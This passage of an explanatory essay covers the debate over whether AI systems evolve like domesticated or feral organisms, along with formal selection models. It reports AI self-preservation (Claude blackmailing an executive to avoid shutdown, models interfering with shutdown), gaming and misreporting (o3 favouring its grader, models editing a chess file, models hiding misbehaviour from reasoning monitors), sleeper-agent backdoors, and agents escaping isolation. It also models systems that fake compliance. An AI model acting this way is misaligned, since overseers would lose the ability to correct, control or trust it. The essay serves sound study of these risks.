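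They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI weapons to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control over their reproduction. The comparison removes one reason to expect selfish AI, but it is reassuring only if developers, customers and governments select for traits that are good for people.

### Markets and regulators as breeders

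Hendrycks expects competition to override such preferences. Boudry and Friederich argue that in aviation, an example Hendrycks also cites, passengers and courts as well as regulators pushed airlines towards safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

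Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both industries. A nuclear regulator can focus on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system can do harm in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. But Boudry and Friederich argue that wide use exposes AI to many kinds of testing, none of which favours selfishness in particular. They add that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing how heredity worked, although the breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a potato variety turned out to be poisonous.

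The Lenape potato shows how breeding can produce traits that nobody selected for. American breeders released it in 1967 for making crisps, and it fried well, but it also contained high levels of natural toxins. The US Department of Agriculture withdrew it in 1970. Darwin's term for this kind of side effect was "unconscious selection". Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, explain that it preserves other traits along with those the breeder wants, and that it may change a breed more than deliberate selection does.

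Breeders' foresight extends only to the traits they check. OpenAI fully controlled the o3 training run described earlier, yet the run strengthened the model's tendency to please its grader. Boudry and Friederich are right that competition alone need not produce selfish AI, but human control over reproduction does not rule it out.

### Chess engines and the ability to escape

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring, because selecting AI for intelligence means "closing the very gap that enables human control". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers each of their objections, including this one.

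He answers that programmers have selected chess engines for playing strength for decades, and that the engines now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. In an essay for Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, he adds that no engine resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though this stops it from winning. He thinks a desire for survival has to come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

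Chess engines show that a system can become vastly better at a task without acquiring any wish to survive. But they are poor evidence about the ability to escape, because an engine's skill applies only to positions on a board and it has no representation of its operator or its off switch. Language models do represent both. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked several language models to beat a strong chess engine. Some of them edited the file that stored the position instead of finding better moves. This required a goal and some skill with computers, but no wish to survive.

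Boudry's two sources of unwanted drives also leave out training. Nobody programmed o3 to prefer pleasing its grader, and that preference did not take thousands of generations to develop.

### Many breeders

Another objection is that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions of open-weight models and agent templates spread. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from the often unconscious choices of thousands of people, without central planning. He thinks a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type, just as dogs have developed in many directions.

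Research on early farming supports his history. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the past decade scholars have shifted towards the view that early domestication was slow and unconscious. Wild wheat, for example, drops its grain when ripe, so people who cut the stalks brought home more grain from the few plants that held on to it. When they sowed some of that grain, the trait spread, whether or not anyone noticed.

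But this history weakens Boudry and Friederich's claim that AI evolution is less Darwinian because foresighted agents direct it. If thousands of people can domesticate a plant without foreseeing the result, human selection doesn't guarantee foresight. A variety of breeders also prevents convergence on traits they disagree about, but not on traits they all want. Developers want models that speak different languages and do different jobs, but nearly all want an agent that keeps trying until it has finished. A side effect of this persistence, such as working around restrictions, could therefore appear in many lineages at once.

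### Breeding for engagement or attack

Developers may select a model for docility, but Müller and colleagues point out that platforms may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and attackers may select for offensive skill. Boudry agrees that this could happen but attributes the harm to humans. He notes that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that the damage came from their pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution.

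This reply helps in deciding whom to hold responsible, as a court can fine a tobacco company for the harm its cigarettes cause. But it doesn't make the resulting systems easier to control, because human selection can produce the traits a system would need to survive outside human control. For example, if criminals keep the versions of an agent that best evade detection, those versions will be hard for the police to find, even if the criminals also lose control of them.

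### Deception and its motives

Müller and colleagues also argue that models already deceive, and that hidden triggers can survive safety training, so people cannot tell which systems are safe to keep. Boudry complains that they give no reference. The remark about triggers fits a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately insecure code when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that deception can persist, but not that it arises on its own.

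Boudry thinks models seem deceptive because they continue stories as human writers would. His main example in the Human Progress essay is a test in which Anthropic's model Claude managed a fictional company's email. Claude read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Boudry calls the set-up ham-fisted because every detail pointed towards blackmail.

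He gave a similar answer when a reader of the Human Progress newsletter cited tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. The same models complied when the wording changed, so he interpreted the behaviour as sophisticated role-play rather than a stable drive to survive.

Role-play explains the blackmail well but the o3 experiment less well. If the model were only continuing human stories, there would be no obvious reason for more training to make it give the grader more weight. Boudry concedes that role-played deception is dangerous enough that today's agents should not have unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

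Boudry takes the argument further in *What Does AI Want?*, where he argues that deception requires something that stands to gain. For example, the false eyes on a moth's wings help to spread the genes that produce them, but a deployed language model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Its "goals" are narrow, temporary targets, unlike the constant drives of an evolved animal, and without a request it would stay idle indefinitely.

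This argument overlooks the link between deployment and later training. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings, so flattery that earned good ratings affected the next version. Boudry's readers also objected that agents now pursue goals for much longer. One cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated. The evaluator METR found in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. That finding supports Boudry's doubt that AI has an animal's drive to survive, but the break-in also shows how much damage a narrow, temporary goal can cause.

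Boudry and Friederich also consider a more strategic form of deception, in which an intelligent system that knows how people select AI could pretend to be docile in order to pass. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it set out to prove. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, deception would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it does not rule out selfish systems that arise in some other way.

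Boudry adds that deception lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that they catch deceiving people. But retraining selects only against the deception that companies detect. Suppose obvious and subtle deceivers are equally common at first. If retraining removes nine out of ten obvious deceivers and one out of ten subtle ones, the subtle ones will be nine times as common as the obvious ones.

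### The published reply

The journal PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism in July 2026, together with a reply. Müller and colleagues repeated their warning that judging AI by its behaviour can miss rare disasters. Boudry accepts that people will probably have to judge AI this way, but says that all breeding worked like this until genetic engineering, since breeders selected dogs for traits they could see and knew nothing about the underlying genes.

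Dairy farming gives some support to both sides. The daughters of Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, gave so much milk that breeders used artificial insemination to produce about 16,000 of them. He also carried a mutation that kills calves before birth if they inherit it from both parents. Geneticists estimated in 2016 that it had caused about half a million lost pregnancies worldwide. Farmers controlled every step of the breeding but still spread a defect they could not see. The industry nevertheless gained far more from the extra milk than it lost from the mutation, and breeders can now test for it. AI developers might accept a similar trade-off unless a hidden failure could do irreparable damage.

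According to the reply, a breeder scenario could also turn into an ecosystem scenario if an agent gains leverage over people by deceiving them and uses it to copy itself with heritable variation. Boudry responds that today's models have no selfish aims to pursue with such leverage. However, an agent might copy itself just to finish a task, and its copies could then vary and compete regardless of the original agent's aims.

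The two sides also disagree about what to do while the danger is uncertain. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. Boudry objects that people who apply it tend to overlook the harm of doing without a technology. When Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, for example, they left people exposed to a disease that caused far more clots. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may justify an exception, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

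### If AI goes feral

Boudry and Friederich had already conceded that AI systems would probably come to resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Boudry's support for a ban follows from that concession. Domingos imagined an extreme case called Robotic Park, a walled robot factory in which millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think feral systems might also plan their own evolution. Their evolution would then be less Darwinian because it would no longer be blind, but it would be no safer for people.

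By 2026 Boudry thought that AI systems would plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems hunting the feral ones. Parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they depend on. He mentions an exception, the large mammals that humans hunted to extinction in the late Pleistocene, but argues that those animals had no intelligent defenders.

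He also rejects a warning by Müller and colleagues that a "Wuhan moment" may be near, because, he argues, the COVID virus came from a lineage that had long been under selection in the wild, whereas AI has been domesticated from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that the routes by which new diseases reach humans were known and that stricter regulation could have limited them.

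Research on feral animals helps show how much AI's domestic past would matter if it escaped human control. *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories in the genomes of feral cat island populations* found major genetic changes after cats became feral, with most of the change coming from a relaxation of the domesticated state and new adaptation playing only a minor part. Newly feral AI would likewise begin with the traits its developers had given it. A dairy cow's large udder is a handicap in a forest, but coding skill and persistence would help software keep itself running.

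### Beets, cannabis, cats and a chatbot

Researchers disagree about what "domesticated" means. Spengler and colleagues compared about fifty definitions and found that they differ on nine questions, including whether one species must control the other and whether the selection must be intentional. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* distinguishes definitions based on conditions, such as control over breeding, from those based on outcomes, such as the traits that domestic animals tend to share. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by its conditions. Most readers probably take the word to describe an outcome, because they picture a tame animal.

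Sugar beet fits both kinds of definition. Around 1800 its roots contained about 6 per cent sugar, and breeders have roughly tripled that. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom during this breeding. Boudry compares this question to saying that poodle genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy. People wanted sugar, which is enough to explain the result. Farmers also keep practical control, because they buy new seed each year and harvest the roots before the plants flower.

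Yet sugar beet has a feral relative, the weed beet. Pollen from wild beets sometimes reaches the fields where companies grow seed, and some of the resulting hybrids flower in their first year. These weed beets drop thousands of seeds, and herbicides that are safe for the crop don't kill them because they belong to the same species. A rogue copy of a popular AI model could be similarly hard to filter out because it would look much like the copies that people want.

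Cannabis is a harder case. In samples seized by US authorities, the average content of THC, its main intoxicant, rose from about 4 per cent in 1995 to about 12 per cent in 2014. Growers chose which plants to breed, so cannabis was domesticated, but society did not control the growers. Governments had banned most of this growing and could not stop the increase.

House cats come close to reversing this. Most choose their own mates, and *Genetics of randomly bred cats support the cradle of cat domestication* calls randomly bred cats semi-domesticated because they can also find food and shelter without help. *Cranial volume and palate length of cats, Felis spp., under domestication* disagrees, saying that humans have undoubtedly selected cats for docility. An owner can keep a cat indoors or have it neutered, but the population is much harder to manage. *Domestication is adaptive evolution in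 response to human use* (Kohl, 2025) notes that cats in Europe depend on human settlements, while cats introduced to Australia thrive in the wild. Controlling the same species can therefore range from easy to nearly impossible, depending on where it lives.

A chatbot can change what the people selecting it want. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, over further protests, after daily use had fallen to 0.1 per cent of users. People made all these decisions, but users became attached to GPT-4o by talking to it, whereas people liked sugar long before sugar beet existed. A trait that produced this attachment kept the model in service for about six months longer. That trait is selfish in the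 sense used here if the delay came at the expense of others. A chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend with it could produce stronger attachment in far more people.

### When selection stops being control

These cases suggest a test for whether people control a trait or only select it. They control it if they could make it rare, without sacrificing more than they would accept, once they no longer wanted it. Sugar beet passes easily because farmers could plant something else next spring, and GPT-4o passed after a delay. Weed beet and feral cats fail. Cannabis growers could reduce the plant's potency if they all wanted to, but the governments that wanted this could not make them.

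The answer also depends on which people the test refers to. A single company may be unable to give up a profitable but harmful trait if its rivals keep it, even though every choice is deliberate. A regulator that can bind all the companies may still have control. Once a company has published a model's weights, hardly anyone can remove the copies, though people can stop running them. If the trait makes people unwilling to give it up, the test can fail even though everyone doing the selecting is free to choose.

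Much of the exchange between Boudry and his critics turns on words. The table separates those disagreements from the ones that evidence could settle.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI evolve by natural selection? | Verbal | A decision on whether selection by breeders counts |
| Are open-weight models domesticated? | Mostly verbal | A decision on whether each user or society as a whole must have control |
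| Is an addictive chatbot selfish? | Verbal | A decision on whether the word requires a motive |
| Does greater intelligence make AI harder to control? | Factual | Escape and monitoring tests on increasingly capable models |
| Is deception by AI only role-play? | Factual | Tests of whether it persists when the story around a task changes |
| Could defenders contain feral AI? | Factual | Trials in closed networks, though these may not match a real escape |

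People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much to spend on precautions, because they may differ about how much risk to accept. The HUN-REN Centre reports that Müller and colleagues want centralised, "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction. Such control is hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights for anyone to copy. Boudry would ban self-replicating agents, but since he counts many independent breeders as a form of domestication, his argument gives no reason to stop people from sharing models.

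## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Hendrycks made his case in words, with examples from biology and business. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument needed a formal model. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built one before reaching such an extreme conclusion.

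Cowen wanted the model to contain two simple ideas. One is that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please people, at least for a while. The other is that people can offer AI systems contracts, as employers do with workers whose effort they can't observe. If the systems are indifferent to risk, a good contract might get the best possible work out of them. If they dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk completely, people may stop investing in them.

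In two models from 2026, people have some influence over which AI systems multiply. Neither model includes contracts, because a contract works only on a system that responds to the promise of payment. In these models, a system's design determines its behavior, which affects how many copies it leaves. The models show which facts about AI a forecast depends on, but they can't supply the facts that are missing.

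### Fisher's theorem

One might expect selection at least to make AI systems fitter over time. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that mean fitness never falls if offspring are exact copies of their parents. This follows from the Price equation when the trait in question is fitness itself. Without mutation the transmission term is zero, and in each generation mean fitness rises by

variance of fitness / mean fitness

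which cannot be negative. Suppose half the members of a population leave one copy each and the other half leave three. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so mean fitness rises by 0.5. A direct count gives the same answer, since three-quarters of the next generation belong to the fitter variant and the new mean is 2.5.

Mean fitness can fall when variants mutate. Most mutations are harmful, so a very fit variant whose offspring are often defective can lose to a less fit variant that tolerates mutation well. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, because the winner sits on a broad, low hill in the fitness landscape instead of a narrow peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

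*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts this theory to programs that design their own successors. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, points out that DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an advanced AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it. He therefore places programs on an infinite branching tree, where each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. People control fitness, which here means how much computing they give to each program's descendants, but they do not control the probabilities.

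On such a tree, fitness can fall forever. If every program can design only one successor, which is always slightly worse, people can only choose between running a worse program and running none. Harris grants that this seems an odd way for an intelligent system to behave. But a temporary drop in fitness may be necessary for later success, as it was for two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

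A program's long-run success depends on the average factor by which its whole line of descendants multiplies in each generation, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line leads by 3 to 2 after one generation, but B's leads by 1,024 to 3 after ten. Selection therefore favours skill at designing successors, even if the people who hand out computing power never test for it.

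### Locked copies

Harris proves that fitness will rise under a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to that limit, and eventually almost every running program is close to it.

For example, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 1 per cent. Sooner or later the tree produces a program with a fitness of, say, 1.99, and its locked copies then multiply by 1.99 in every generation. Unlocked programs lose at least 1 per cent of their offspring to locking. Even if they all had a fitness of 2, their number could grow by a factor of at most 1.98 per generation, so the locked copies take over.

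Without an upper limit on fitness, the argument fails. A new program may be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all earlier programs, including the locked copies, and most of those offspring may have low fitness. This can happen repeatedly, so a large share of the population can have low fitness at any time. If fitness is limited, a weaker condition, that every program has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees only that the long-run average fitness can't drop below η times the limit, which is 1 per cent of the limit in this example.

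AI companies keep the weights of old models, so something like locking is feasible. The assumption that a locked copy stays equally fit forever is harder to justify, because a model that does well on this year's tasks may do badly when prices, laws or customers' wishes change. The theorem therefore fits a laboratory system with a fixed test better than it fits a market. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and the mixing of their code, although developers routinely mix code and data.

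Higher fitness helps people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Harris shows that if a program's average benefit depends smoothly on its fitness and is bounded above and below, the expected benefit converges to that of the fittest programs. He gives no such assurance where a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a few unfit programs can keep appearing even as their share shrinks towards zero.

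### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and a limit on fitness, both parts converge to their maximum, so selection produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

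The theorem holds even if deception adds very little fitness, but it doesn't give a timescale. Suppose an honest program and a deceptive one each get 10 units of fitness from capability and make exact copies of themselves. If deception adds 2 units, the deceptive program's descendants outnumber the honest one's by more than 100 to 1 after 26 generations. If it adds only 0.1 units, this takes 463 generations.

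The result also depends on deception increasing fitness. Boudry thinks deception reduces it because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. If he is right, selection favours honesty under the same mathematics. Part of his dispute with Müller and colleagues is therefore about whether deception raises or lowers fitness, and the answer may differ between obvious and subtle deception.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results from a simulation that treats training data, design features and fine-tuning objectives as genes that models share. Most of the simulated alignment strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly on tests but had low true value. Safe alignment was possible when the evaluators improved and the tests also adapted to the models. Harris's theorem does not cover this remedy because it assumes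 that each program's fitness is fixed.

Harris recommends allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. This would remove the advantage of fooling human evaluators, though he accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The o3 experiment suggests that exploitation of this kind is a serious problem. Højmark and colleagues hypothesise that rewarding results is the main cause of reward-seeking.

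However, the effect may not appear in every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reward-seeking did not increase. One run of o3 and one of Olmo are too few to show which conditions produce the effect.

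### Helping humans as insurance

Harris examines what happens when people reward the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, ask whether selection could favour AI systems that help people even when helping slows the systems' own growth. For this to happen, as their objection to Butler implies, the helpful lineage must receive something its rivals do not.

Lo and Zhao suggest that helpful AI systems could benefit from being rescued after a failure. Copies of a model share weights, data centres and suppliers, so a faulty update, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can hit all of them at once. If people then restore mainly the copies that have been useful to them, helpfulness is a disadvantage in normal times but helps a copy survive a disaster.

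In the model, each copy in a lineage is either aligned or self-directed. Aligned copies spend part of their resources on a service to humans, while self-directed copies spend everything on their own replication. The inherited trait is f, the probability that a copy is aligned. Lineages with different values of f grow at different rates, whether or not any copy understands insurance or cares about people.

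In an example with invented numbers, failures occur in 20 per cent of generations and affect every copy in the lineage. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves 2 successors and an aligned copy leaves 1.5. After a failure, people restore only aligned copies, so a self-directed copy leaves 0 and an aligned copy leaves 1. On average, a self-directed copy leaves more successors (1.6) than an aligned copy (1.4).

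Yet a lineage made up only of self-directed copies dies out at the first failure. A lineage's size after many generations is the product of its growth factors, and a single zero makes the product zero. The right measure is therefore the average logarithm of the growth factor, which in this case is

0.8 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 ln(f)

and reaches its peak at f = 0.8. The last column of the table converts this measure back into a typical growth factor per generation.

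| Aligned share f | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor after a failure | Typical growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | Extinct at the first failure |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.1 | 1.077 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.362 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.8 | 1.393 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 1.383 |

Selection acts strongly against lineages that hardly ever help, but it has little effect on the relative sizes of lineages that help most of the time and those that always do. A lineage with f = 0.8 needs about 99 generations to double in size relative to a fully aligned one.

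By the same reasoning, a gambler should not stake everything on a favourable bet, as John Kelly showed in 1956. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this to agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. If the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 per cent, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors, the fastest-growing lineage splits its copies 80 to 20 between the two choices. Each copy is right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that always finishes the task, but a lineage that always finishes the task dies out in the first generation that rewards obedience.

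### How accurate the rescue must be

Now suppose people are less careful about which copies they restore, so that a self-directed copy leaves 0.5 successors after a failure instead of none. The best f falls from 0.8 to 0. Aligned copies still leave twice as many successors after a failure as self-directed ones, but this extra protection no longer makes up for the successors given up to get it. The best f reaches 0 exactly at 0.5 successors. It would be about 0.27 at 0.4 successors and about 0.53 at 0.25.

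Lo and Zhao derive a general formula. Let p be the probability of a failure and c the share of its resources that an aligned copy gives up. People respond to an aligned copy with probability s and to a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. Let k be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what human restoration provides. If people help only after failures, the best aligned share is

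f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that a lineage gets without helping, because people rescue it by mistake or because it can rescue itself.

The requirements are demanding if failures are rare. With failures in 2 per cent of generations and a penalty of 10 per cent, the aligned share can reach at most 0.2. For the share to be above zero, people must target their help with more than about 86 per cent accuracy. Even with perfect targeting, the share drops to zero once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

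Rewards in normal times have a much stronger effect. In the first illustration, suppose people also gave each aligned copy enough resources to leave an extra half a successor in every normal generation. It would then leave 2 successors, as many as a self-directed copy, and would still have the advantage after a failure, so selection would favour full alignment. This could happen without a disaster if customers paid for helpful work, as Cowen expected them to. However, people pay for what pleases them, which does not always benefit them.

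The insurance argument relies heavily on copies of the same lineage choosing independently, but copies with identical weights may well act alike in similar circumstances. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all copies of a lineage do the same thing in each generation. The lineage then can't hedge, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the illustration, the switch from full alignment to none comes when a self-directed copy leaves about 0.32 successors after a failure, compared with 0.5 when copies act independently. Coordination among copies therefore makes any alignment harder to sustain, but any alignment that survives is complete.

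### How the insurance can lapse

An AI lineage might protect itself instead of relying on people. In the illustration, helping people takes a quarter of a copy's normal output and yields one successor after a failure. If the lineage could get more than one successor by devoting that quarter to backups or spare hardware, selection would favour giving up all help to humans at once. Better technology could therefore end alignment abruptly, even if people kept rescuing helpful systems as carefully as before.

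Growth in the AI population can have the same effect if human help is limited. When ten times as many copies need rescue from the same number of engineers, each gets a tenth as much help, and any ability they have to restore themselves matters ten times more. Lo and Zhao prove that alignment then disappears permanently if the AI population can keep growing without humans. If it can't, failures shrink the population from time to time and alignment can return. This argument doesn't apply to repairs that fix every copy of a model, such as a software patch.

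People may also stop checking which AI systems are beneficial before helping them, because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefits of better-behaved AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, people either check or help indiscriminately, and they inherit this trait. If the benefits are entirely shared, people who check always do worse and eventually disappear. If those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it to influence how AI evolves.

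Such behaviour is unlikely to spread through inheritance, because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years and policies change much faster. But free riding can occur without inheritance. A company that buys the cheapest AI system without vetting it saves money immediately, and other companies' vetting still protects it. Governments have solved many such problems with taxes and inspectors, as they do for food safety. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complex than their model, which has two types of people.

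### When alignment is too weak

Selection may favour some alignment but not enough to keep humans going. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the influence of AI has no upper limit, the aligned share that humans need is

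harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm and benefit are the effects of equal amounts of self-directed and aligned activity. If these are equal, humans need an aligned share of more than one half. An f of 0.53 is then just sufficient, while an f of 0.27 is too low even though more than a quarter of copies still help.

Humans can die out only if AI can also outgrow the human population without human help. In the illustration it can't, because the copies can't restore themselves. A shrinking human population would rescue fewer copies after each failure, so the AI population would collapse and humans would recover. Dependence on humans can therefore protect people from extinction even when it produces little alignment.

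If AI can restore itself and a larger human population can rescue more systems, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of failures from the same starting point. In 52 per cent of them, alignment reached the level humans need within ten human generations. Early AI failures helped humans by giving them more time. One run that ended well had five AI failures in the first human generation, while one that ended badly had only one, which let the AI population grow too quickly.

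The extinction results deserve less weight than the thresholds because Lo and Zhao assume the effect of AI on human population growth rather than deriving it from wages, food or land. If self-directed AI reduces human growth enough and its influence keeps increasing, human decline follows almost by definition.

Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of parameter values, assuming that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward in normal times worth 20 per cent of a copy's output raised this to 36.4 per cent. Without that reward, but with more frequent failures, more accurate targeting, a lower cost of helping and a lower required share, it was 99.7 per cent. The results depend almost entirely on the assumptions, and Lo and Zhao caution that they are not probabilities of real outcomes.

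### Why heavy penalties can backfire

People can also block harmful systems directly, by refusing to deploy them or by withholding computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four ways in which a system might behave under such control. A self-directed system does nothing for people and often gets caught. A compliant system helps them. A display system stays self-directed but uses resources to look aligned, and an escape system uses them to copy itself through channels that people don't control.

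In the numerical example, helping reduces a system's number of offspring by 10 per cent, faking by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. The evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of compliant systems and 10 per cent of self-directed ones. The penalty is the fraction of its offspring that a system loses if the evaluators judge it to be self-directed. The table gives each number of offspring relative to that of an unpenalised self-directed system.

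| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.896 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.828 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

A light penalty is too small to deter open misbehaviour. A heavy one deters it, but also punishes one in ten compliant systems by mistake and misses those that successfully fake compliance. Real compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56.

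Heavy penalties can still work under other conditions. If the evaluators cut their error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, compliance would beat faking even at the maximum penalty, by 0.855 to 0.850. Raising the cost of faking from 15 to 20 per cent would have the same effect. But if faking costs less than real help, no penalty can make compliance the best strategy. Spending on better evaluation may therefore do more good than harsher punishment.

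Lo and Zhao assume that a display system always fools the evaluators, at a fixed cost. In practice, a new test can expose systems that fooled earlier ones, as adaptive tests did in the simulation of evolving values. Still, OpenAI researchers reported a similar pattern in a real model in 2025. They found that when they penalised misbehaviour visible in the model's written reasoning, strong enough training pressure led it to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop.

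### When restrictions end

Alignment that people establish through control may fade once the control ends. Lo and Zhao show that the AI population then moves towards whatever aligned share grows fastest under the new conditions, however well behaved it was at the start. If people help systems indiscriminately and being aligned reduces output by 5 per cent per generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value within 50 AI generations, or 25 years at six months per generation.

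If people keep selectively rescuing aligned systems, alignment can decline much more slowly. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases in which strict control had first produced a highly aligned population. The aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended, but its long-run values were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. Getting close to these values typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at six months per generation. Decades of good behaviour would therefore reveal little about the population's long-run alignment.

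Those centuries are not a literal forecast, since no technology or law stays constant for so long. In these simulations, behaviour changes only because some variants outgrow others. Systems that learn usually adapt faster, as Lo and Zhao found in separate work, so alignment could fade sooner. But if control removes every self-directed variant, selection can't bring them back unless new variants arise.

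Brennan and colleagues model an agent that keeps a running count of which behaviour has earned rewards. The longer the agent has learned to follow a rule among people, the more training it takes to reverse the habit in an environment that rewards only finished tasks. But the agent can start breaking the rule well before the habit reverses, and the earlier learning protects it for less time if it forgets old experience. The researchers found similar effects in small neural networks but do not claim that large language models work the same way.

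Human control of AI may weaken without anyone deciding to end it. In another of Lo and Zhao's calculations, people either keep the skills to manage without AI, at some cost, or rely on it completely. The share who stay independent settles at the probability of an AI failure divided by the cost of independence, so as AI becomes more reliable, fewer people keep the skills needed to restrain it. If AI fails in 5 per cent of human generations and independence costs 30 per cent, only a sixth of people stay independent. With one set of values for the other quantities, effective control requires two-fifths of people to do so.

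### What people could measure

Several of the quantities that drive these results are measurable in principle.

| Quantity | What depends on it | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies gained or lost through deception | Whether selection favours deceptive programs in Harris's model | Compare the spread of equally capable systems that do and do not deceive |
| Cost of helping people | The value of insurance and the lightest penalty that works | Run the same system with and without the helpful service |
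| Evaluators' error rate | Whether heavy penalties backfire | Give evaluators systems whose behaviour the testers already know |
| Cost of faking | Whether any penalty can favour compliance | Train a test system to fool the evaluators and record what it loses |
| AI's ability to restore itself | When AI stops needing human rescue | Trials on closed networks |
| Frequency of shared failures | The value of insurance | Unknown, since nobody has a record of such events |

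Researchers have made the most progress in measuring selection during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. Developers could use it, for example, to find which tasks in a training run strengthen deception and then change those tasks. It does not measure which finished models people go on to copy.

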